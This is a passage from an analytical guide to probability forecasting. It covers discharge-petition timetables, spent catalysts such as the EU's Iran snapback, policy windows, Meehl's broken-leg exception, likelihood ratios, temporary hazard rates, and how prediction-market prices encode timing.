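Even a majority that has removed the main veto may run out of time. After a discharge petition gets its 218th signature, it must wait seven legislative days before a signer can call it up, and the Speaker then has two more to hold the vote. No Labels' *Why discharge petitions are gaining traction in today's House* explains that no legislative days pass while the House is out of town.

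The Major Richard Star Act would let more combat-injured veterans collect full retirement pay and disability benefits together. A discharge petition to force a House vote on it reached 218 signatures on 15 September 2026, the day before the House was due to leave until after the midterm elections. Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) therefore expected a vote no earlier than November. A forecaster asked whether the vote would happen by the end of October should have given a probability close to zero, even though a majority of the House had signed the petition.

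A petition to extend health insurance subsidies ran into a similar problem. The subsidies were due to expire at the end of 2025, and that deadline helped persuade a few Republicans to sign. But the petition didn't reach 218 signatures until 17 December, and the House then went home for the holidays, which pushed the vote into January, after the deadline.

A procedural timetable can also be too pessimistic, because the people who run the procedure can often shorten it. When Grijalva signed the Epstein petition, its backers expected a vote by early December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grijalva Swearing-In Paves Way for Vote to Release Epstein Files* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported the same day that Speaker Johnson would schedule the vote for the following week and try to use a fast-track process that needs a two-thirds majority. The petition was written for H.R. 185,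 but the bill that became law was H.R. 4405, according to the action log in Plural Policy's *Epstein Files Transparency Act*. The bill therefore seems to have passed by Johnson's route rather than through the petition. He was going to lose the vote anyway, and waiting three more weeks would presumably have prolonged the damaging coverage of his party.

The first Epstein bill became law seven days after its discharge petition got its last signature, but that speed is a poor precedent. Massie's petition for a second bill, which would let victims and others sue over withheld records, reached 218 signatures on 11 November 2026. ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) put the earliest floor action at 2 or 3 December, after the Thanksgiving recess. So a forecaster needs the earliest date that the rules guarantee, the earliest date that the leaders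 could arrange, and some idea of whether the leaders want to hurry. When an outcome needs several bodies to act, such as a Brazilian law rather than a vote in one chamber, both dates have to allow for every remaining stage.

### Has the trigger already been used up?

Some catalysts work only once, and after that, a rate that includes their effects will be too high. The Council of the European Union amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. An Opus 4.6 agent, asked to forecast whether it would do so again between 15 October and 31 December, gave a 95% probability on both of its runs. FutureSearch found no qualifying act until March 2026.

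The record didn't support a forecast of 95% even if nothing had changed. The four acts give only three gaps, each two or three months long. The window closed three months after the September act, so another gap of the usual length would have resolved the question yes. Laplace's rule for three successes in three trials gives 4/5, or 80%. The agent's Brier score on the question was 0.90, and a forecast of 80% would have scored 0.64.

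The larger problem was the cause of the September act. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. A UN Security Council resolution endorsed the deal and allowed its participants to bring back the old UN sanctions, a procedure known as snapback. Once a participant gave notice that Iran was breaking the deal, the sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and Just Security points out that the snapback power would have expired with it.

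Britain, France and Germany therefore had to use the power by then or lose it. They gave notice on 28 August, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named the October expiry as the first reason for their timing. By 27 September the Security Council had not passed a resolution to stop the process. Two days later, the EU reimposed all the nuclear-related sanctions it had suspended or ended under the deal (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972*, 2025). The package consisted of six legal instruments, according to the law firm Steptoe.

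After that, the October deadline could not prompt further action, because the Europeans had already used their power to restore the old sanctions. The agent had this information and noted that the package was "comprehensive, potentially reducing the immediate need for further action", but it dismissed a pause of several months because that would break the established pattern.

FutureSearch argues that all of the 2025 acts were building toward the September package, but it offers no evidence for this about the acts of February, April and July. The Council also amends its sanctions for more ordinary reasons. In March 2026, for example, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/775* (2026) removed six people and two organizations from the sanctions list after a review, and updated five other entries. The Council could have made similar changes in November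 2025 without any deadline, so a forecast near zero would also have been wrong.

A better approach is to sort the past acts by cause and keep only those whose cause could still operate, which excludes the September act. If all three earlier acts were routine, the Council had about a 3/8 chance of making a routine change each month, and the chance of at least one more in two and a half months was about 69%. If only one was routine, the chance was about 28%. Reading those three acts would therefore have helped the forecaster more than any further evidence that the Council acted every two or three months. In either case, the forecast should probably have been somewhat lower, since the Council had just overhauled its lists.

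Other deadlines recur. A government that passes its annual budget at the last minute will face the same pressure next year, so a rate that includes budget deadlines can stay valid for decades. Before applying a rate to the period after a deadline, a forecaster should check whether the deadline will recur.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that stalled proposals suddenly move when three usually separate streams (problems, policy proposals and politics) come together in a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) summarize a window as a time when people pay close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to adopt it.

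Attention often fades before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so it helps to have one ready. Years of failure lower a stalled bill's base rate, but they also leave it with a finished text and people who know how to argue for it, an advantage that its record doesn't show.

Cairney and Zahariadis say that most windows close before anyone can use them. This is a useful warning to a forecaster who has just spotted one, although nobody has put a number on "most". DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis present the theory as designed mainly to explain how issues reach the agenda. Reaching the agenda may not be enough, since the Brazilian package spent months there as item 16. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats why agenda items fail to become policy as a separate puzzle.

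According to the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon's account, a window can close because the problem appears to have been solved, a crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. The EU's September package is an example of the first, while the Star Act faces the lack of a single alternative. Weeks after Democrats launched their petition in May 2026, Republicans proposed a rival bill that included the same benefit but paid for it by cutting benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnea. Some veterans' groups and some Republicans objected, and the rival bill stalled too. Almost everyone involved wanted veterans to have the money, but they couldn't agree on where the $11 billion should come from.

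The main weakness of Kingdon's theory for forecasting is that it easily fits any result. Cairney argues that the flexible metaphor of streams and windows, often treated as the theory's strength, is its weakness, and that most scholars who use it do so superficially. An analyst can always attribute a bill's passage to an open window or its failure to a closed one. A forecaster needs questions that can be answered in advance, such as how many signatures a petition lacks or how many legislative days remain. Kingdon's list is most useful for suggesting which of these to ask.

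### Broken legs

An event can pass all of these tests and still leave open whether the forecaster should adjust the base rate or abandon it. The best-known argument for abandoning it comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared expert judgment with simple formulas. Some psychologists of the time, including Gordon Allport, denied that a rate among similar people gives any one person's chance. Meehl defended the use of such rates but allowed an exception. Suppose that a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the forecaster then learns that he has just broken his leg. The argument for overriding the formula has four premises:

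1. The formula is reliable for cases like those in its data.
2. Hardly any of those cases involved a broken leg, so the formula takes no account of one.
3. The forecaster knows for certain that the professor's leg is broken.
4. People who have just broken a leg almost never go to the cinema that evening, and the forecaster knows this without needing the formula's data.

It follows that the forecaster should ignore the 90% and predict that the professor will stay at home.

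The usual objection is that people are too quick to see broken legs. A confident statement, a rumour or an upcoming meeting can feel as decisive as a fracture, and a forecaster allowed to override the formula whenever something feels decisive will soon be relying on judgment alone. That would usually be a mistake. Meehl reported in his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of 136 studies had found expert judgment more accurate.

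Defenders of the exception reply that it covers only facts that are rare, certain and causally decisive. A common fact is already part of the rate. An uncertain one may turn out to be false, and one that only makes the outcome less likely calls for adjusting the rate instead of overriding it. Few catalysts meet all three conditions. The 218th signature on the Epstein petition was rare and certain, and it was close to decisive for a vote in the House, but it did not determine what the Senate or the president would do. COP30 was certain to take place and rare for Brazil, but many bills on the environmental caucus's list could have missed it without embarrassing the government much. The Argentine election was certain to happen, but nobody knew the result.

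Suppose a forecaster cuts a forecast from 90% to 5% whenever a fact looks like a broken leg. If the fact is decisive and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.0025, a gain of about 0.81. If the fact is irrelevant and the true chance is still 90%, the expected score worsens from 0.09 to about 0.81, a loss of about 0.72. These overrides improve accuracy on average only if more than about 47% of the apparent broken legs are real.

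Few forecasters know their own figure for that percentage, but those who record their overrides can estimate it and use it to make a better forecast than either number. If a third of the facts that look decisive really are, the chance of the event is roughly zero in that third of cases and 90% in the others, so the best forecast is 60%.

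## Turning the event into a number

Most catalysts make an outcome more or less likely without settling it, so the forecaster has to decide how far to move the probability. If there are records of past cases with and without such an event, the forecaster can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio estimated from those records. If there are no such records but the forecaster can judge whether the process has changed, it is easier to take a weighted average of two forecasts, one assuming it has changed and one assuming it hasn't. If the event matters only for a few weeks of a longer window, the forecaster can raise the hazard rate for those weeks alone.

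### Multiplying the odds

A catalyst's likelihood ratio depends as much on past failures as on past successes, but the failures are harder to find because journalists rarely report that a summit ended with a bill still in committee.

Suppose that 30% of the bills in some class pass, and that 80% of those that passed had a summit ahead of them. The forecast for a new bill with a summit ahead of it depends on how many of the failures had one too:

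| Share of failures with a summit ahead | Likelihood ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 77% |
| 20% | 4 | 63% |
| 40% | 2 | 46% |
| 80% | 1 | 30% |

In the last row, most of the bills that passed had a summit ahead of them, and the summit is still worthless as evidence.

Counts like these rarely exist, so forecasters usually have to estimate the ratio. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how the CIA tried this in 1967. Its analysts reviewed the evidence from 1962 on whether the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba. They started from odds of ten to one against in January 1962. For each piece of evidence, they estimated how much more likely it would be if the missiles were coming than if Moscow meant to send only other military aid.

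Most of this evidence was ambiguous. The analysts gave signs of friction between Fidel Castro and Moscow a ratio of 1 to 1.2, slightly against the missiles. They gave reports that a well-placed Cuban had hinted at a dramatic new capability by September a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favour. They thought those reports had only a 50% chance of being accurate, so they raised the ratio to the power of 0.5, which reduced it to about 1.2. They rated the signs of friction 80% reliable and raised that ratio to the power of 0.8. After these corrections, the two items almost cancelled out.

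By mid-September the odds against the missiles had fallen to three to one, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. The result is less impressive than it looks because the analysts of 1967 knew about the photographs and may have chosen different ratios than they would have in 1962.

Ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. More than 200 agents and refugees had reported missiles in Cuba before 1962, and aerial photography had confirmed none of the reports. If analysts had given each report a ratio of 1.1 and multiplied them all together, they would have increased the odds by a factor of about 190 million. Zlotnick's rule was to combine items so closely related that judging them separately would count the same evidence twice.

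Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) have since run a larger test of the method, with language models doing the estimating. Their system, described in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, first calculates a base probability, usually from a statistical model. It then lists relevant facts that the base leaves out, merges those with a common cause, and gives each remaining one an odds multiplier. They compared it with an agent that used the same language model but weighed the evidence in prose. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system had a Brier score of 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, against 0.134 for the prose agent. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the system scored 0.087 and the prose agent 0.103.

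The multipliers improved on the base probability in every setting, but sometimes only slightly. On 369 questions about whether a value such as a share price would cross a threshold, they improved the base probability's score from 0.098 to 0.094. In a test on 37 events, leaving out the check for common causes worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, though that is too few events to establish much.

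After the stock questions resolved, the researchers had a language model compare each multiplier with what happened. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Far more multipliers were too strong than too weak. The model knew how prices had moved, and traders absorb news faster than legislatures do, so the pattern may not carry over to politics. Still, a forecaster who has estimated a ratio of 5 by feel has some reason to try 3 as well.

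### Averaging two forecasts

Often the forecaster can't say how many past failures had a similar event ahead of them but does have a view on whether this event has changed the process. If c is the probability that it has, the forecast is:

P = c × P(if the process has changed) + (1 − c) × P(if it has not)

Suppose a stalled bill has a 30% chance of passing under the old process and an 85% chance if the leadership now wants it passed, and the forecaster is 70% sure that the leadership does. The forecast is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 69%. The 30% comes from the usual reference class, ideally limited to cases without such an event. The 85% should come from cases where the leadership wanted a bill passed, and the 70% from the tests of whether an event changes incentives or removes a veto.

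The 85% is the easiest of the three inputs to get wrong. A forecaster who has just worked out why the leadership will act tends to set it too high, but leaders who want a bill can still lose a vote or run out of time. A forecaster can also set it too low by counting one doubt twice, lowering both the 85% and c because the summit might not matter. The 85% should reflect only what could go wrong after the process has changed.

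If the event might not happen, c has to include that uncertainty. If a summit has a 90% chance of going ahead, and a 78% chance of changing the leaders' minds if it does, c is 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.70. The formula also assumes that the old rate still applies when an event doesn't have the expected effect, but sometimes the event makes the outcome less likely. If there were a 10% chance that negotiations would collapse and leave the bill with only a 5% chance of passing, the forecast would be 0.7 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.1 × 5%, or 66%.

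The forecaster can check the result by converting it back into odds. Moving from 30% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 5, which is a strong claim about one event. If they can easily think of several failures that had a similar event ahead of them, c or the 85% is probably too high.

### Raising the hazard for a while

Some catalysts matter only briefly. A summit may give a government a reason to pass a bill beforehand but very little reason afterwards. The forecaster can start from a hazard (the chance that the bill passes in a given month if it hasn't already) and raise it only for the month before the summit.

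With a hazard of 5% a month, the chance that the bill passes within two and a half months is 1 − 0.95^2.5, or 12%. If the hazard rises fivefold to 25% for one of those months, the chance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.95^1.5, or 31%. A forecaster who thinks the rise is as likely to be real as not should average the two, which gives about 21%, nine percentage points more than with no rise.

The most damaging mistake is to assume the rise lasts longer than it does. A monthly hazard of 25% over the whole two and a half months would give 51% instead of 31%. A brief rise matters less over longer windows, because the bill had a fair chance of passing anyway. Over a full year, one month at 25% raises the chance from 46% to 57%.

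The calculation also assumes that the hazard returns to normal after the event. It may fall below normal if supporters lose interest once the summit is over. If the hazard is zero for the last month of the window, the 31% becomes 27%. A deadline can have the same effect if it makes people act sooner without making them more likely to act at all. The deadline then raises the forecast for a question that closes soon after it, but not for one that closes a year later.

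The method needs the ordinary hazard, how much the event raises it, and how long the rise lasts. Forecasters can usually estimate the ordinary hazard from a historical record, but they seldom have one for the size of the rise unless somebody has studied what happened after many events of the same kind.

### The catalyst's own track record

A catalyst also belongs to a reference class, so before forecasting that a disaster or scandal will lead to a law, a forecaster can look up how often similar events have led to one.

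Mass shootings in the United States have one of the better-studied records. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, in *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), collected more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from the 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They compared the change in gun legislation after a mass shooting in the state where it happened with the change in all other states, so a nationwide rise in gun bills wouldn't count as an effect of one shooting. Legislators also don't choose when a shooting happens, as they often do with a summit or a deadline, so it is easier to tell cause from coincidence.

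In an article updated after the May 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Poliquin reports that state legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting, and that deadlier shootings had larger effects. The totals average about 16 bills and 2.6 new laws per state per year, so a 15% increase is two or three extra bills. About 16% of all the bills became law. If the extra bills had passed at the same rate, a shooting would have produced about 0.4 of an additional law.

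The laws passed after a mass shooting depended on which party controlled the legislature. Republican-controlled legislatures passed significantly more laws loosening gun restrictions, while Democratic-controlled ones didn't tighten restrictions more than usual. Shootings drew legislators' attention, but this didn't lead to the stricter laws a forecaster might have expected. So the likelihood ratio depends on the exact question. A shooting should raise the forecast for a looser gun law in a Republican-controlled state, but hardly change the forecast for a stricter one in a Democratic-controlled state.

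The size of the Republican effect is less certain than its direction. Law Street Media, reporting on an earlier draft, put it at a 75% increase in laws that loosen restrictions. Because that figure refers to the number of laws, a forecaster can't apply it by multiplying the probability of a law passing by 1.75. Suppose a legislature has a 30% chance of passing at least one such law in an ordinary year. If laws pass independently of each other, that means an average of about 0.36 a year. Raising the average by 75% gives 0.62, which makes the chance of at least one law 46%, compared with the 53% from multiplying 30% by 1.75.

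Single cases would have been a poor guide to these effects. California passed several gun laws after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, but that count should be compared with the number it would have passed anyway. Texas dropped its licence requirement for carrying handguns in 2021, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. That fits the pattern for Republican states but falls outside the one-year period in which the researchers measured the rise in bills.

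In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) scored how restrictively 14,585 state legislators voted on gun bills from 2011 to 2022. They compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with others who never did. The average change in voting after a shooting was close to zero, and the data rule out shifts larger than about a fifth of the normal spread between legislators. School shootings and shootings with many deaths had no measurable effect either.

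John McKinney, the Republican who represented Newtown in the Connecticut Senate, is an apparent exception. He helped pass a strict gun law after the Sandy Hook shooting, and his score moved sharply towards restriction. But Chen and Kappelman found that shifts of that size were just as common among legislators with no shooting in their district. Nearly all of the change also appears in his 2012 score, and the shooting did not happen until 14 December of that year.

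A likely explanation for both studies' results is that shootings change which bills legislators introduce much more than how they vote. One California Republican told the researchers that party leaders had put the cost of each tweet about gun control at a million dollars, to be spent defending the seat at the next election. The researchers couldn't confirm the story, but if it is true, the event left the legislator's incentives almost unchanged. Their comparison would miss a change in views that affected legislators nationwide equally.

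Like other base rates, a catalyst's record can go out of date. The state law data end in 2014, and Poliquin writes that the gun control movement has since become better funded and organized. Several states tightened their laws after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Poliquin's article also described action in Congress as elusive, a fair reading of the record after dozens of shootings, but a month after Uvalde, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, its most significant gun law in decades.

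Disasters have a similarly weak record. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) examined 85 countries over eight years. They found that, after allowing for national income, neither the number nor the severity of disasters was generally associated with better policy for reducing disaster risk.

Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015), in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, analysed 419 climate laws passed in 63 countries between 1990 and 2012. Countries that hosted the annual UN climate conference (COP) passed about twice as many climate laws as expected in the year of the meeting and the two years after it, with a wide margin of error of about 1.2 to 3.1 times. Countries may volunteer to host when they already have laws on the way, but the researchers found no significant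 rise in the two years before a summit, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

This study is the closest thing to a track record for the catalyst in the Brazilian case. If a bill has a 30% chance of passing and a summit doubles its hazard, the chance rises to 51%. Across the study's margin of error, that chance ranges from 36% to 67%, which covers most of the gap between the two systems' forecasts of 35% and 70%. The study therefore supports giving COP30 real weight, but its estimate is too imprecise to determine how much.

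It is also an imperfect match for the question, which concerns votes in one chamber over eleven weeks. Fankhauser and colleagues counted completed national laws over three calendar years, and their yearly counts don't separate laws passed just before a summit from those passed just after. Hovi, Stankovic and Steinebach point out in *Does Hosting a COP Summit Drive Climate Mitigation?* that hosts often announce targets or climate laws in the run-up. If governments concentrate their efforts in that period, the effect in October 2025 could have been larger than the three-year average.

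### If the inputs are guesses

One objection to all this is that most of the inputs are made up. Nobody knows that c is 0.7, and the arithmetic may only make an opinion look like a measurement. The instructions for one forecasting system, printed in *AlphaBet* (2026), say that "a guess passed through a simulation remains a guess", and so tell the system to skip any calculation whose inputs it would have to invent.

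That is true, but a forecaster who skips the calculation still has to give a probability, and that will be a guess too. People are also bad at combining their own guesses. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which people read invented intelligence reports and gave a likelihood ratio for each. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 that war was coming, they typically concluded that the odds were 2 to 1. They may have been right to be cautious, but in that case their ratios were too high, and they wouldn't have noticed the conflict without the calculation.

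There is also some evidence that numbers based on judgment carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to study whether more precise probabilities are more useful. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* cites research from the Good Judgment Project as evidence that asking experts for a number adds information. This work concerns final forecasts, though, and inputs such as c are harder to check because nobody observes them directly.

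Zlotnick's answer was to go over the evidence several times with different figures and see whether the conclusion changed. In the example that gave 69%, the forecaster can move each input across the range that seems reasonable while holding the other two fixed:

| Input | Range tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the process has changed (c) | 40% to 90% | 52% to 80% |
| Chance of passing if it has | 70% to 95% | 58% to 76% |
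| Chance of passing if it has not | 15% to 40% | 64% to 72% |

The forecast depends most on c, so an hour investigating whether the leadership really wants the bill would be more useful than an hour refining the base rate, which can move the forecast by only eight points. The forecast ranges from 37% with all three inputs at their lowest to 90% with all three at their highest, and anyone who reports the 69% should include that range.

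In other problems the base rate matters most. The evidence in the Cuban exercise multiplied the odds by about 3.3 between January and mid-September 1962. With starting odds of ten to one against, the result was a probability of 25%. It would have been 53% with starting odds of three to one against, and only 10% with thirty to one against. The Soviet Union had never shipped strategic missiles to another country, so no historical record could have shown which starting odds were right. Zlotnick suggested that in such cases an analyst might do best to report how far the evidence had shifted the odds, which would at least have warned policymakers that the danger was growing.

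A forecaster who must give a single number should use the average value of each input, not the most likely one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that c is 0.9 and a 40% chance that the forecaster has misread the leadership and c is only 0.2. The average is 0.62, which gives a forecast of 64%. Using the more likely value, 0.9, would give 80%.

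## Allowing for the date and revising as it nears

Most forecasting questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date. The answer depends on whether it will happen at all and, if so, when. A forecaster can correctly expect an event and still get the question badly wrong by misjudging the timing.

The US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows the difference. On the prediction market Polymarket, traders could bet on a strike by any of several dates. Each contract paid one dollar if the strike came by its deadline, so a price of $0.20 implied a probability of about 20%. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, give these prices from one week before the strike (the last two columns are calculated from them):

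| Deadline | Price | Chance of a strike since the previous deadline | Hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 0.20 | 20% | 3.1% |
| 31 March | 0.63 | 43% | 2.5% |
| 31 December | 0.75 | 12% | 0.1% |

A strike by February is also a strike by December, so subtracting each contract's price from the next one's gives the chance of a strike between their two dates. Traders thought a strike that year was likely and that March was the most likely month. Someone who looked only at the February contract would have concluded that traders thought a strike was unlikely.

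The traders knew something about timing, but they couldn't pick the date. They put 20% on a strike in the first week. If they had expected a strike by the end of the year with 75% probability but had no idea when, a constant hazard over the 313 days would have put only about 3% on that week. But in mid-January the contract for a strike by 31 January had reached 0.78, and it lost. The February contract traded near 0.60 on 30 January and stood at 0.07 one day before the strike.

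### How much prices reveal about dates

To see how common this was, Fan and colleagues used 3,686 Polymarket markets on geopolitical conflicts to identify 208 unscheduled events that had happened. They used an AI agent to find the first web report of each event, then checked whether the most heavily traded contract that the event settled as a yes had been priced at 0.50 or higher. For comparison, they did the same with 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose dates traders knew in advance.

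| Time before the first report or announcement | Geopolitical events priced at 0.50 or more | Central-bank decisions priced at 0.50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |

The share for geopolitical events rose to 64% six hours before the report and to 78% one minute before, although some of that late rise may come from earlier reports that the searches missed.

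Known dates can't explain the whole gap, because central banks usually hint at their decisions, while governments usually give no hint of a planned airstrike. Among the geopolitical events, the median price one day ahead was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, but 0.32 for both military strikes and ceasefires.

Still, the deadline made a large difference. One day before the event, the median price was 0.10 for contracts that expired within a day after it and 0.78 for those with at least 90 days left. For the 72 events with two or more deadlines, the median price was 0.43 for the nearest deadline and 0.72 for the farthest. In many of these cases, traders expected the event to happen, but later than it did.

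The researchers also measured how much of the information in prices concerned timing. They found 338 sets of contracts on the same question with different deadlines, and treated each set's daily prices as a single forecast of when the event would happen. The price for the last deadline gives the probability that the event happens within the period. Dividing the price for an earlier deadline by that price gives the probability that the event happens by the earlier deadline, if it happens within the period. For Iran, that is 0.20/0.75, or 27%.

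They graded these forecasts with the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits exactly into one part for whether the event happens and one for when. The forecast from the three Iran contracts alone gave the period in which the strike happened a probability of 0.75 × 0.27, or 0.20. In base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 0.42 bits for doubt about whether there would be a strike and 1.91 bits for doubt about when.

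They then compared each part with a forecast that lacked the relevant information. The baseline for whether the event would happen was the base rate for questions with a similar time left, and the baseline for when it would happen was a constant hazard. Prices improved on the base rate by 0.25 bits per forecast and on the constant hazard by only 0.04, so about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

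That fraction is uncertain. The sets came from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, and the margin of error for the timing part includes zero. The fraction is low partly because an event that never happens has no date to get right. On the days that belonged to events that did happen, a third of the total, the timing gain was 0.11 bits.

Of the timing information, 96% came from days when prices already implied at least a 50% chance of the event. When prices implied less than a 20% chance, the dates they implied were less accurate than those from a constant hazard. So a forecaster who thinks an event is unlikely should usually spread its probability evenly over the window, unless there is a reason not to, such as something on the calendar.

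A few large accounts seemed skilled at betting on dates, but once the current price was known, their recent purchases did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within days.

A forecaster estimating the chance of an event in the next week should use the prices of contracts with different deadlines together. The nearest contract that covers the week may run for another month, so its price is too high for a seven-day question. Fan and colleagues interpolated between deadlines by assuming a constant hazard from each one to the next. On seven-day questions, this gave a Brier score of 0.033, compared with 0.062 for the single contract. But an event followed within seven days only 3.9% of the time, and always forecasting 3.9% would have scored about 0.038. Interpolation was only slightly more accurate than that, and the single contract was much less accurate.

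### Why accuracy misleads

Polymarket reported in 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 0.50. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because 74% of the platform's yes/no markets settled by September 2026 had resolved no, so someone who answered no to every question would have been right 74% of the time.

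A forecaster can therefore be highly accurate and still miss many events. In 100 markets where 26 resolve yes, a forecaster with 90% accuracy makes ten mistakes. If all ten are events the forecaster thought unlikely, they missed 38% of the events that happened.

Fan and colleagues recommend also reporting recall, the share of actual events that had been priced at 0.50 or higher. One week before the strike on Iran, 25 contracts on it were still trading. Seven expired before the strike, and all were correctly priced below 0.50. The strike settled the other 18 as yes, but only the eight with deadlines at the end of March or later were priced above 0.50. Accuracy was 60% (15 of 25) and recall was 44% (8 of 18).

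Recall can mislead too, since someone who always says yes gets 100%. It also counts every event with a low forecast as a miss, even if the forecast was right. If ten possible strikes each have a 30% chance, about three will happen, and a forecaster who correctly said 30% each time will have a recall of zero. So the 56% shows that Polymarket prices don't reliably warn of unscheduled events, but it doesn't show that traders misjudged the odds. Testing that requires also looking at the events that didn't happen, and allowing for the known bias in the prices of unlikely outcomes.

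### Deadlines and last-minute agreements

A constant hazard is a poor assumption for negotiations, because a deadline tends to push agreement towards the end. In 1988 the economists Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published experiments in which people bargained for a fixed length of time, and agreements bunched up near the end. Changing the bargaining conditions affected this pattern much less than it affected other features of the outcome.

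Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In a sample that Williams described in 1983, 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% settled on the day of the trial.

Economists still disagree about the cause. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016) attributes it to brinkmanship, in which negotiators imitate the demands of truly stubborn ones and hold out, even though they are unsure exactly when the deadline will arrive. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) instead proposes that a bargainer who has lost track of the time may rationally reject a final offer. A simpler possibility is that negotiators lose little by waiting until the deadline is close, while conceding early gives something away.

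In any of these cases, a long wait without a deal is weak evidence that talks will fail. Suppose that a negotiation has a 60% chance of producing a deal within 100 days, and that 70% of deals come in the last 30 days (both numbers are invented). Out of 100 negotiations, 18 reach a deal in the first 70 days, 42 reach one in the last 30, and 40 fail. After 70 days, 82 negotiations are still without a deal, and 42 of them will succeed. The forecast should therefore be 51%, only nine points lower than at the start. With a constant hazard, it would have dropped to 24%.

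The bunching shows when deals tend to come, not how likely they are. Negotiators who hold out until the last minute can misjudge each other and end up without a deal, so the 60% has to come from a base rate for similar talks.

The deadline also has to matter to the negotiators. Many forecasting questions close on 31 December only because their writers chose that date, and the parties lose nothing by acting on 2 January instead, so there is no reason to expect a late rush. Even a real deadline has much less effect if the parties can easily extend it, so the forecaster should check whether they have done so before.

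### How a forecast should fall when nothing happens

If an event could happen at any time during a window and the hazard is constant, a forecast of 30% at the start should fall to about 16% by the halfway point if the event hasn't happened. The chance of getting through the whole window without the event is 70%, so the chance of getting through half of it is the square root of 0.70, or about 84%.

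When a forecast depends on one dated event, the passing of time before that date is not a reason to lower it. If a committee can approve a proposal only at its meeting on a fixed date, a 30% forecast of approval should stay at 30% through the quiet weeks before the meeting, then fall to zero if the committee doesn't approve the proposal.

Many real forecasts combine the two. The last column of the table below assumes a 22% chance that a meeting 60% of the way through the window produces the outcome, and a steady background chance of 10% over the whole window. Together these also give a 30% chance at the start.

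| Share of the window gone, with no event | Constant hazard | One dated meeting | Meeting plus background chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| 75% | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| 90% | 4% | 0% | 1% |

Halfway through the window, the forecast could reasonably be anywhere from 16% to 30%, depending only on why it started at 30%. Forecasters should therefore write down how much of their forecast depends on each date. If the organizers postpone the meeting until after the window closes, the forecast should drop at once to the background chance.

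A forecast should fall faster as time passes if the forecaster is unsure of the hazard. Suppose the 30% is an even split between a proposal that has a 60% chance and one that its sponsors have quietly abandoned. If half the window passes without the event, abandonment becomes more likely, and the forecast should fall to 14% instead of the 16% it would be if the hazard were known.

The February contract on Iran fell from 0.20 to 0.07 by the day before the strike, which is roughly the decline that the passing of time alone would produce. If traders had kept the hazard constant and received no useful news, the price should have been about 0.06 with two days left and 0.03 with one. The strike surprised them, but the falling price was not in itself bad forecasting.

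### Is a predictable decline irrational?

If forecasters know their estimate will probably be lower next week, it may seem that they should lower it now. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that slow, predictable updating is a sign of poor reasoning, and that a good forecaster's probabilities should move like a random walk.

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that today's forecast has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, not the most likely one. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 100 days, with a constant hazard. Tomorrow there is a 99.6% chance that the event will not have happened and the forecast will be 29.75%, and a 0.4% chance that it will have happened and the forecast will be 100%. The average is still 30%. The forecaster expects many small falls and a slight chance of one large rise, and lowering the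 forecast early would ignore that possibility.

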